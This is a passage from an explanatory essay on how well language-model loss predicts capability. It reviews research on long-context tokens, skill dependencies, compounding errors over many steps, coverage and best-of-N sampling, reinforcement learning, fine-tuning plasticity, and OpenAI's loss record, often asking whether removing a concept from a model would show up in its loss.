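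They then measured the perplexity of various models on 50 of these reports and compared it with the models' scores on three tests of long-context ability. If perplexity predicts this ability well, models with lower perplexity should score higher, so the correlation should be close to −1.

| Tokens counted | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
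| All tokens, with more weight on those that distant text helps | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Giving the important tokens extra weight was not enough, because the many routine tokens still obscured the result. Choosing the key tokens also required a capable model. An 8-billion-parameter model chose them almost as well as one with 72 billion, but the method failed when each model chose its own.

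Fang and colleagues also changed the training objective to put more weight on tokens that distant text helped to predict. After 100 steps of further training on books, Llama 2 scored 24 per cent on LongEval with the usual objective and 46 per cent with the new one. The gains in other settings were often smaller and occasionally absent, and each step required about 80 per cent more computation. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can leave a skill underdeveloped when it contributes little to the average loss. Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for their copying task, where the training signal from the one wrongly copied symbol shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

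Distant text can make many tokens slightly easier to predict and a few much easier. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made more than 40 per cent of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. This appears to contradict the claim that only a few tokens matter, but its figure includes every improvement, however slight, whereas Fang and colleagues counted only large ones.

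Later work mostly supports the diagnosis but finds limits to the remedy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity predicts task performance well for short texts but much less well for long ones. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested a technique that lets a model read longer texts. On an arithmetic task with 8,192 tokens of context, the technique cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but the paper warns that such a drop doesn't mean the model can reason successfully over the longer text.

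The tokens that matter for one skill may not matter for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for predicting which styles of step-by-step reasoning work best. On its short problems, perplexity weighted towards long-context tokens did worse than ordinary perplexity, with correlations of about 0.6 compared with 0.82. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids choosing the tokens in advance by training a neural network to forecast test scores from the losses on individual tokens. This works better than forecasting from the average loss.

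A model's average loss can even rise while its performance improves. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) gave nine open models further training that rewarded them for predicting any suitable synonym, not only the exact word in the text. The models became better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, which made up about 24 per cent of tokens, but their overall perplexity rose slightly. They did better on tests of factual and scientific reasoning than models given ordinary further training, but no better on common-sense questions. On the factual tests, better prediction of content words apparently mattered more than slightly worse prediction of other tokens.

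### Skills that other skills depend on

A skill can also be indispensable because other skills depend on it. The simplest account of how skills contribute to loss leaves this out. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, each of which the model either has or lacks. As in *Effective Frontiers*, each unit lowers the loss in proportion to how often it is useful, so an efficient learner acquires the most often useful ones first.

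They assume that the k-th most common unit is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). If every unit saves the same number of bits where it applies, a model that has learned the n most common units has a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. This matches the smooth curves researchers observe when they train larger models. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise argues that these curves come from the increasingly rare patterns in natural data rather than from network design.

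Michaud and colleagues measured α to be about 0.083 for the Pythia models. By their formula, the most common skill would then apply at 8 per cent of tokens, the thousandth most common at about 45 in a million, and the millionth at about one in 40 million. If each skill saves 2 bits where it applies, losing only the thousandth would add about 0.00009 bits per token. But all the skills after the thousandth would together account for more than half of the loss that learning could remove.

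Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles that appeared with very different frequencies, to check that the mechanism can work. The average loss fell smoothly, but the networks learned to solve each puzzle quite suddenly. The pattern was less clear in real language, where loss on most tokens fell at several different model sizes. This suggests that most predictions draw on more than one skill, though the researchers acknowledge that it could also mean that models don't learn in separate units at all. They also treated the units as independent, and say that a "hierarchical dependency graph" might be more realistic.

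Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, consider how skills combine. They first ask why small changes in loss go with large changes in ability, and answer that most of the loss is irreducible. Under a scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, increasing a very large model's training data from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers its loss only from about 1.95 to 1.79 nats, but nearly halves the reducible part, from 0.34 to 0.18.

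Arora and Goyal connect the reducible part of the loss to understanding with a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. People know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has one bit of loss on a question about the pronoun, all of it reducible. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's errors on such comprehension questions closely track its reducible loss on ordinary text.

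In their theory, understanding a piece of text requires several skills drawn at random from a large set. They prove that a low overall error rate then guarantees competence at most skills, no matter which texts the errors occur in. For example, it might guarantee that at least 80 per cent of skills fail in no more than 16 per cent of the texts that need them. If the reducible loss halves, the same guarantee holds for pairs of skills, and if the loss halves again, for sets of four. They estimate that each halving takes about ten times as much data and a model ten times as large.

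Applied in reverse, this result implies that doubling the reducible loss would weaken the guarantee from pairs of skills to single skills, while the 1.4 per cent increase in our earlier illustration would hardly change it. But the guarantee covers only most skills, so it can leave out one that someone deliberately removed.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common skills and each text needs five. Losing one skill spoils about 5 texts in 10,000. Among the texts that need any other given skill, only about 4 more in 10,000 fail, because the two skills rarely occur together. But the lost skill also belongs to about 170 billion possible sets of four skills, most of which no training text has combined. Although these are only 0.04 per cent of all such sets, a user whose work depends on one of them could no longer do that work.

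Real skills often depend on a shared concept. For example, someone who doesn't understand logarithms will struggle with the pH scale, decibels, earthquake magnitudes, the brightness of stars and the time an investment takes to double. Suppose a model needs to understand logarithms to predict 10 tokens per million well in passages about logarithms, and needs each of these five other skills for another 20. Having the relevant skill saves 2 bits on each of these tokens. In the passages about logarithms alone, removing the concept adds 0.00002 bits per token to the model's average loss. If the other five skills fail completely without it, that adds another 0.0002. The model has then lost all six skills, but its average loss has risen by only 0.00022 bits per token, 11 times the first estimate.

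### Doesn't wide use make a skill expensive?

A natural objection is that a concept many skills depend on should have a high bit value, because it is useful in many places. The logarithm example shows that this is partly right. When skills fail completely without a prerequisite and matter at different tokens, the prerequisite is worth at least as much as all of them together.

The objection succeeds when the dependent skills are common in the test text. Suppose that 100 skills ranked near the thousandth all need the same concept, and that each saves 2 bits where it applies. With the frequencies from Michaud and colleagues' formula, the concept is then worth about 0.009 bits per token, several times the value in our original example. Removing it would noticeably raise the loss. A developer who measures the loss after a removal will catch the damage to these skills, even without knowing that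 they depend on the concept, as long as improvements elsewhere don't hide it.

It fails when the dependent skills are rare. If the same 100 skills ranked near the millionth, the concept that supports them all would be worth only about 0.000005 bits per token. Its worth depends on how often the text requires the dependent skills, not on how many of them there are. Some of the most valuable expert knowledge is probably like this, since specialists use it constantly but produce only a tiny share of all text.

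The bit value can also be too low because a model can predict some text from memory, without using the knowledge being valued. For example, a model may predict that a jet engine is louder than a conversation, and give typical decibel figures for both, because it has seen them many times. Without understanding logarithms, it could still predict these passages, so its loss would barely rise, but it couldn't work out how loud two engines are together or answer similar questions with unfamiliar numbers.

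The last case is a skill that people need only after the model's release. A company might use a model to run laboratory equipment or manage a computer network, work that people rarely write down step by step. The average loss on web pages and books therefore doesn't reflect what the model's prerequisites contribute to that work. This is the limiting case of the dilution bound, where the average loss guarantees nothing about the skill. The developer could partly solve the problem by measuring loss on records of the deployed model's work, where the same prerequisite would come up more often and so have a higher bit value. But those records exist only after deployment, and experiments that remove a concept usually take place before then.

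## Do small losses grow over many steps or further training?

A model that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 98 per cent per step, the chance is 13 per cent. A drop of one percentage point per step, which a short test could easily miss, cuts the model's success rate on the long task by almost two thirds.

This calculation assumes that all steps are equally reliable, that they succeed or fail independently, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Under the same assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the length H at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level s, where p is its success rate per step:

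H = ln s / ln p

The length at which success and failure are equally likely is 69 steps at 99 per cent and 34 steps at 98 per cent.

If each step has one right answer and the model samples from its probabilities, this even-odds length is 1 divided by the loss per step in bits. The loss is 0.0145 bits per step at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 0.0291 at 98 per cent, so an extra 0.0146 bits per step halves the length. For steps of about 15 tokens, all of which must be right, that is only 0.001 bits more per token. The same increase shortens the length by a larger factor if the model is more reliable. For a model that starts at 99.9 per cent per step, the length falls from 693 steps to 62.

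Sinha and colleagues mainly use the formula to argue that ever smaller gains in per-step accuracy can keep doubling the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the even-odds length, and raising it to 99.75 per cent doubles it again.

### A test with running totals

Sinha and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on a task they designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It must give each total without writing out any reasoning.

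All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, although most of the models had nearly the same accuracy on the first turn.

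The models also became less accurate as a run went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. The growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced each model's previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they made more errors when the history contained more. This is probably because next-token training teaches a model to continue whatever pattern is in the text, including a pattern of wrong answers.

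This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also helped when models received many words at once. Without reasoning, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If each addition were an independent step, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. Their losses would differ by only 0.0006 bits per step. This comparison is rough, because a model can split a long sum into parts instead of working through it in order.

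### When mistakes don't multiply

In the running-total test, one wrong total counts as failure even if the model later corrects it. Many real tasks allow corrections. For example, a programmer can run tests, find a bug and fix it. If a check catches 90 per cent of a model's mistakes and the model then redoes those steps, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, and one that gets 98 per cent right has an 82 per cent chance. Without the check, their chances are 37 and 13 per cent.

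Repeating the whole task also helps if someone can recognise a correct result. The better model needs 2.7 attempts on average and the worse one 7.5, so the lost percentage point nearly triples the number of attempts, but the worse model can still complete the task. Without a reliable check, extra attempts may help much less. When Sinha and colleagues let models answer several times and took the most common answer, the models completed only slightly longer tasks.

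Errors may also cluster in a few tasks. If a model's accuracy per step stays at 99 per cent on 98 per cent of tasks but drops to 49 per cent on the rest, its average falls to 98 per cent, as before, but its success rate on 100-step tasks falls only from 37 to 36 per cent. The model now fails nearly every task in the affected group, while its performance on the others is unchanged. Removing a concept probably resembles this case more than a uniform drop.

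### Coverage

Retries help only if the model gives good answers enough probability to produce one in the attempts available. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by comparing the model with a reference distribution, such as the answers that experts would write. For a prompt x and an answer y drawn from the reference, they define

Cov_N = probability that (reference probability of y) / (model probability of y) ≥ N

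Cov_N is the share of reference answers to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the probability that the reference assigns them. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Suppose 100 problems each have one reference proof. If the model assigns the proof a probability of 1/50 on 97 problems and one in a million on the other three, Cov_100 is 3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues relate this quantity to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. They prove that if Cov_M is at most one half, 2M ln(1/ε) attempts are enough to bring the model's success rate to within Cov_M + ε of the reference's. For the 100 proofs, with M set to 100 and ε to 1 per cent, 921 attempts guarantee a success rate within 4 percentage points of the reference's.

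They also prove that good coverage is necessary in the worst case. For any model and any N, there is a task on which the success rate of best-of-N is lower than the reference's by at least half of Cov_2N. In this task, the only correct answers are those to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of the reference's probability, so N attempts succeed at most half as often as one draw from the reference. A real task may be easier, since it may accept good answers that the reference rarely or never gives.

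Coverage can fall sharply with almost no effect on average loss. Suppose a change to a model lowers the probability of a useful approach to a problem from 2^−7, or 1 in 128, to 2^−20. The expected number of attempts before the model tries the approach rises from 128 to about a million. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 attempts falls from over 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The loss rises by 13 bits wherever the approach is the right continuation. If that happens once in ten million tokens of ordinary text, the average loss rises by 0.0000013 bits per token. At the recent rate of improvement on OpenAI's test text, loss falls by that amount in about three minutes.

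### Why loss is a poor guide to coverage

The KL divergence between the reference and the model is the part of the loss that training can reduce. It equals the average, over reference answers, of the logarithm of the ratio in the definition of Cov_N. Cov_N depends only on how often that logarithm is at least ln N. The average can be small even when the model is far less likely than the reference to give a few of the answers, or large because of a few answers that hardly matter.

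Chen and colleagues do prove a bound that connects the two:

Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

D is the divergence over the whole answer in nats, so it grows with the answer's length, like the bounds on success rates given earlier. At a divergence of 0.001 bits per token, guaranteeing that Cov_N is at most 10 per cent requires an N of about 2,800 for answers of 1,000 tokens and about 10^30 for answers of 10,000 tokens.

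Coverage is often much better than this bound suggests. Chen and colleagues trained small Transformers to find paths through graphs of different lengths. A fixed share of the problems was too hard for the models to learn. The divergence grew in proportion to path length because each failure added more to it, but coverage stayed the same because the share of failures did not change.

The same distinction explains why a model needs less training data for good coverage than for low divergence. An answer that occurs once in 10,000 examples probably won't appear in a training set of 1,000. If it doesn't, the model that best fits the training set gives it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.01 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with a limit on Cov_N that doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the answers. A model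 that gives many training answers too little probability, by a factor of N or more, loses about ln N nats on each of them, so it can't be the model that fits the data best.

That is reassuring about typical answers but not about rare ones. Chen and colleagues show that if good answers to a task make up a tenth of the reference data, coverage failures can be ten times as common on the task as in the data. If good answers make up only one part in 10,000, the guarantee is useless. The theorem also assumes that some permitted model matches the true distribution, which may not hold after a developer blocks a concept. Without that assumption, next-token training can produce a model that is exact on common prompts but, on rare prompts with two right answers, almost never gives one of them. This can happen even when another permitted model covers every answer and is only slightly wrong on the common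 prompts.

In another graph experiment, nine problems in ten followed one rule for choosing a path and the tenth followed the opposite rule, but working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. As training went on, the divergence kept falling, while coverage first improved and then got worse. A simplified calculation shows how loss can fall while coverage gets worse. A model that gives each rule's path a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per path. Changing the probabilities to 90 per cent for the common rule and 10 per cent for the rarer one lowers the average loss to 0.47 bits, but problems that follow the rarer rule then need ten attempts on average instead of two.

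Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between versions of a model by counting the test answers that one version makes at least N times as probable as another does. A developer who had removed a concept from a model could use this method to find answers that had become much less probable than in the original, provided that the test included them.

### Can reinforcement learning restore a missing skill?

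Reinforcement learning might turn a rare success into a reliable one, but the model has to succeed at least once first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using GRPO, a common method in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. If every answer fails, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem's rewards.

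If reinforcement learning samples answers in groups of 16, an approach that succeeds once in 128 attempts appears in about one group in nine. If its probability falls to 2^−20, it appears in about one group in 65,000. A loss increase too small to notice can therefore determine whether the model ever finds the approach during reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only amplifies those the model gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts at each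 problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

The original models could reason their way to correct answers and were not just guessing. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on 25 very hard problems that an original model had occasionally solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that an original model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that it had seemed able to solve only after the training. *Select and Improve* (2026) attributes most of the gains in its experiments to choosing better among strategies already in the pretraining data, and reports no new reasoning patterns.

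Other experiments support the view that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes one in which Yuan and colleagues taught models to apply functions f and g separately but never showed them f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the two, and they could then use the skill in new settings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that practice on solvable parts can build chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. Longer training also helped in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, where another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent.

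*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new abilities inside the network and found 13 features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than a newly solved problem, because the original model might still have produced the same reasoning in a small share of attempts.

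Part of the disagreement is about the number of attempts. Raising an approach's probability from 2^−20 to one half only amplifies what the model could already do, but it gives a user who can make only 1,000 attempts an ability they could not practically use before. Qu therefore asks whether a model, before reinforcement learning begins, ever produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each part of the solution separately.

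Reinforcement learning can make a solution more reliable if the model has all the parts and sometimes puts them together. In tests on three small models, Qu found that some versions could perform every part reliably yet learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. If a part is missing, the model may have to be taught it first. Two recent reviews reach similar conclusions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that new behaviour is most likely on tasks at the edge of a model's competence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only after fine-tuning had supplied the basic skills.

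Cai and colleagues found that a small number of teacher solutions may be enough to help a model solve more problems. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points.

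After removing a concept from a model, a developer can sample many answers to see whether the model still uses the concept occasionally, and can test the component skills one by one. The developer can use the results to estimate how easily later training would restore the concept.

### When lower loss makes a worse starting point

Lower pretraining loss doesn't always make a model better after further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction-following and about 2 per cent lower on several standard tests, roughly level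 with a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch to find the cause. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters, and the loss rose more in models with longer pretraining. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Longer pretraining improved the models but also made them more fragile to such changes, and eventually the added damage outweighed the improvement. Smaller adjustments could reduce the damage, although sometimes the model then learned the new task less well. The researchers did not see this reversal in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may appear only later in larger models, if at all.

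Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar reversal when they changed only weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. The researchers trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at different settings, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning tasks.

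| Weight decay | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Increase over the default (bits per token) | Average score on five general tests before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 2.6088 | – | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 0.017 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 0.141 | 56% |

After fine-tuning, both versions with higher loss did noticeably better than the default on the new tasks. The version with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. Its loss was 0.017 bits per token above the default's, 17 times the increase in our earlier examples. Before fine-tuning, the version with a weight decay of 1.0 had clearly been worse than the default on the general tests.

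These cases are exceptions, since lower pretraining loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and used only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning or much larger models might give different results. Stronger weight decay also changes how a network organises everything it learns. They found that it made information easier to extract from the models' internal representations and reduced overfitting to the training text, either of which could explain the better results. Removing a concept has no obvious benefit of this kind to offset the lost knowledge.

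## How closely has capability followed loss as models improved?

Across models from many companies, those that predict text better have generally also scored better on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. This pattern is the main reason for treating loss as a guide to capability, and it gives a rough estimate of how much capability changes with a given change in loss. The fine-tuning experiments in which models with higher loss did better are notable exceptions.

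### Bits per character and test scores

A model that predicts text can also compress it, because arithmetic coding can store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on it. A lower loss therefore gives a smaller compressed file. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models by how well they compressed text. It measured bits per character instead of per token because the models had different tokenizers.

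The researchers used three collections of recent text that the models were unlikely to have been trained on: web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. They then gave the models 12 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. Nineteen of the models were general-purpose. The other 12 specialised in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own area.

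Average test scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93. Models were typically 3.1 percentage points from the line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.94 or −0.95. Two models with unusual designs, Mixtral and Jamba, also fitted the line for coding, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one kind of network.

In a line fitted to the 19 general-purpose models, the average score falls by about 2.2 points for each increase in loss of 0.01 bits per character. At four characters per token, a typical figure for English, 0.01 bits per character is 0.04 bits per token. The concept in our earlier example, worth 0.002 bits per token, would then be worth about 0.1 points. That difference is too small to detect on these tests, since rewording a prompt can move a score by several points.

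A given drop in loss came with a larger rise in score on coding tests than on knowledge tests. Falcon-7B had a loss of 0.649 bits per character on web pages and averaged 47.9 per cent on the knowledge tests, while Llama-2-70B had a loss of 0.527 and averaged 63.1 per cent. The score rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each 0.01-bit drop in loss. On Python code, Falcon-7B had a loss of 0.393 bits per character and averaged 8.5 per cent on the coding tests, while Deepseek-coder-33B had a loss of 0.225 and averaged 52.0 per cent, a rise of about 2.6 points per 0.01 bits.

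The relation also depends on measuring loss on the right text. When Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict knowledge scores, the correlation was much weaker. Textbooks predicted scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, better than web pages did. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either alone. A developer who wants to know how a removal affected a model's chemistry ability should therefore measure loss on chemistry text, and the same slope gives no reason to trust the average loss over all text.

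These results have some limits. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen some of the test material in training. They tested models only before fine-tuning, and only on short inputs. They also excluded poorly trained models, whose scores would have been too noisy. They warn that the line may not hold for abilities that have not yet appeared.

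### A curve instead of a line

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and at first found no clear relation, partly because pretrained models often fail coding tests for trivial reasons, such as writing "to do" where the answer should be. On one test, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers with no usable code.

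To remove this source of error, the researchers briefly trained every model on 4,995 examples in the right format. They chose examples similar to what the models had already seen, so that the training would teach the format without adding knowledge. After this training, StarCoder2-3B gave only one empty answer. The researchers also widened the tests from writing Python to explaining, repairing and reasoning about code in several languages.

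With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the average score. A straight line through the scores themselves fitted less well. Under the logarithmic relation, a given rise in loss lowers any model's score by the same proportion, so a rise that takes one model from 20 to 19 per cent would take another from 80 to 76. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw a straight line because they looked at only part of the curve.

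The curve's shape matters to anyone altering a strong model, because the same small rise in loss lowers a strong model's score by more points than a weak one's. On a straight line, both would lose the same number of points. The curve must flatten on any particular test as scores approach 100 per cent, since no model can score higher.

Individual tasks followed the curve less closely than the average did. Code repair scores were especially scattered, and the fit was worse for the database language SQL than for Python. On one test of many programming languages, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family only because of its results in C and C++. The researchers say the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its loss.

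### Skills that appear below a certain loss

Some abilities show no improvement over a long stretch of falling loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models of several sizes as they trained on the same English and Chinese text. On some tests, scores rose steadily from early in training. But on MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and Chinese counterparts of both, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb.

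A pattern like this can appear even when progress is steady, if a test gives credit only for completely right answers. Du and colleagues therefore also used measures that give partial credit, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct choice, and still found the thresholds.

They also found that models with equal loss performed equally when the data, tokenizer and design were the same, so they describe these abilities in terms of loss rather than model size. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer.

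A small increase in loss that pushes a model back across a threshold takes away little ability. Scores start to rise at the threshold, so a model just past it is only slightly better than chance. Extrapolating from models that haven't reached the threshold is a larger danger. Someone who studied only models with a loss above 2.2 would have concluded that loss had no effect on school mathematics, and would have been badly wrong about models with lower loss.

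A developer could make the same mistake when testing the effect of removing a concept from a model. They might remove it from a small model, find no effect on a hard skill and conclude that the removal is harmless. But if the small model was already at chance on that skill before the removal, the test could not have shown any damage. The developer would have to repeat the test on a model that has the skill.

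### How scoring blurs the relation

Multiple-choice scores lose much of the regularity in a model's probabilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how these scores are calculated in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve tests. The calculation starts with the model's loss on the correct answer, which falls fairly regularly as models grow. It then converts the loss into a probability, compares this with the probabilities of the other choices, and marks the answer right or wrong. The relation with scale weakens over these steps.

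Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss mainly because they also depend on how the probability of each wrong choice changes. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong choice 1 per cent, with the rest going to words that are not among the choices. A larger model gives the correct answer 4 per cent and the same wrong choice 5 per cent. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is one bit lower, but it gets the question wrong.

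Similarly, a removal might lower the probabilities of the correct answer and the most likely wrong answer together, leaving the score unchanged, or it might shift a little probability between them and change many answers. Comparing the probabilities before and after a removal gives more information than counting correct answers.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing results on 46 tasks to see how often performance, after a suitable transformation, improved in a straight line as pretraining loss fell. Only 39 per cent of the tasks fitted this pattern closely. On others, performance was erratic, jumped suddenly or got worse as loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could completely alter the trend.

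This can be true even though Huang and colleagues found strong correlations on individual tests, because they chose well-known tests and well-trained models, and matched the text to the subject. Averaging over a dozen tests also cancels many of the irregularities, so loss could predict the average well but be a poor guide to performance on a randomly chosen task.

Task performance looks more predictable in a study from Apple, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), but loss plays a smaller role in the prediction. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. With the ratio of training data to model size fixed, the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests fell as a simple power of training compute.

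Suppose that, under such a law, ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm of accuracy. A model with 50 per cent accuracy would then reach 71 per cent with ten times the compute and 84 per cent with a hundred times.

In many earlier forecasts, researchers predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better on larger models, because errors in the two stages compound. So capability can grow regularly with scale even where loss is a poor intermediate step. However, their models shared a training recipe, and their compute-to-accuracy law doesn't obviously apply to a model altered after training, since the compute spent on it doesn't change.

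### OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2026

The strongest case for loss as a guide to capability comes from the developers of the largest models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 that the company had tracked the same kind of measure for years and matched its values to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led the company to build its later reasoning models. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. The model that began solving open mathematical problems was at about 0.76.

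At four characters per token, the overall slope found by Huang and colleagues implies that the whole fall in loss, about 0.33 bits per token, would correspond to a gain of about 18 points on their tests. That figure poorly describes the difference between an early chatbot and a model that solves problems mathematicians could not. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, so no fixed set of tests could have measured the whole change. He thinks loss is more likely than benchmarks to stay informative.

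The floor on loss is unknown, and losses are hard to compare between companies that use different test texts. Pachocki warns that loss also does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

The choice of text matters within one company, too. Pachocki reports losses on code because OpenAI relies on those figures most today, but says code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

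Even if the figures are sound, they rank the models without showing what each one can do. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. At the 2026 rate of improvement, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in roughly five or six months.

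### Years when loss and capability moved separately

This measure barely changed in the middle of OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 did better but was also a larger model. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, including the move to reasoning models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. This narrower claim is consistent with OpenAI's results from those years.

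In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, even though its pretraining loss was hardly moving.

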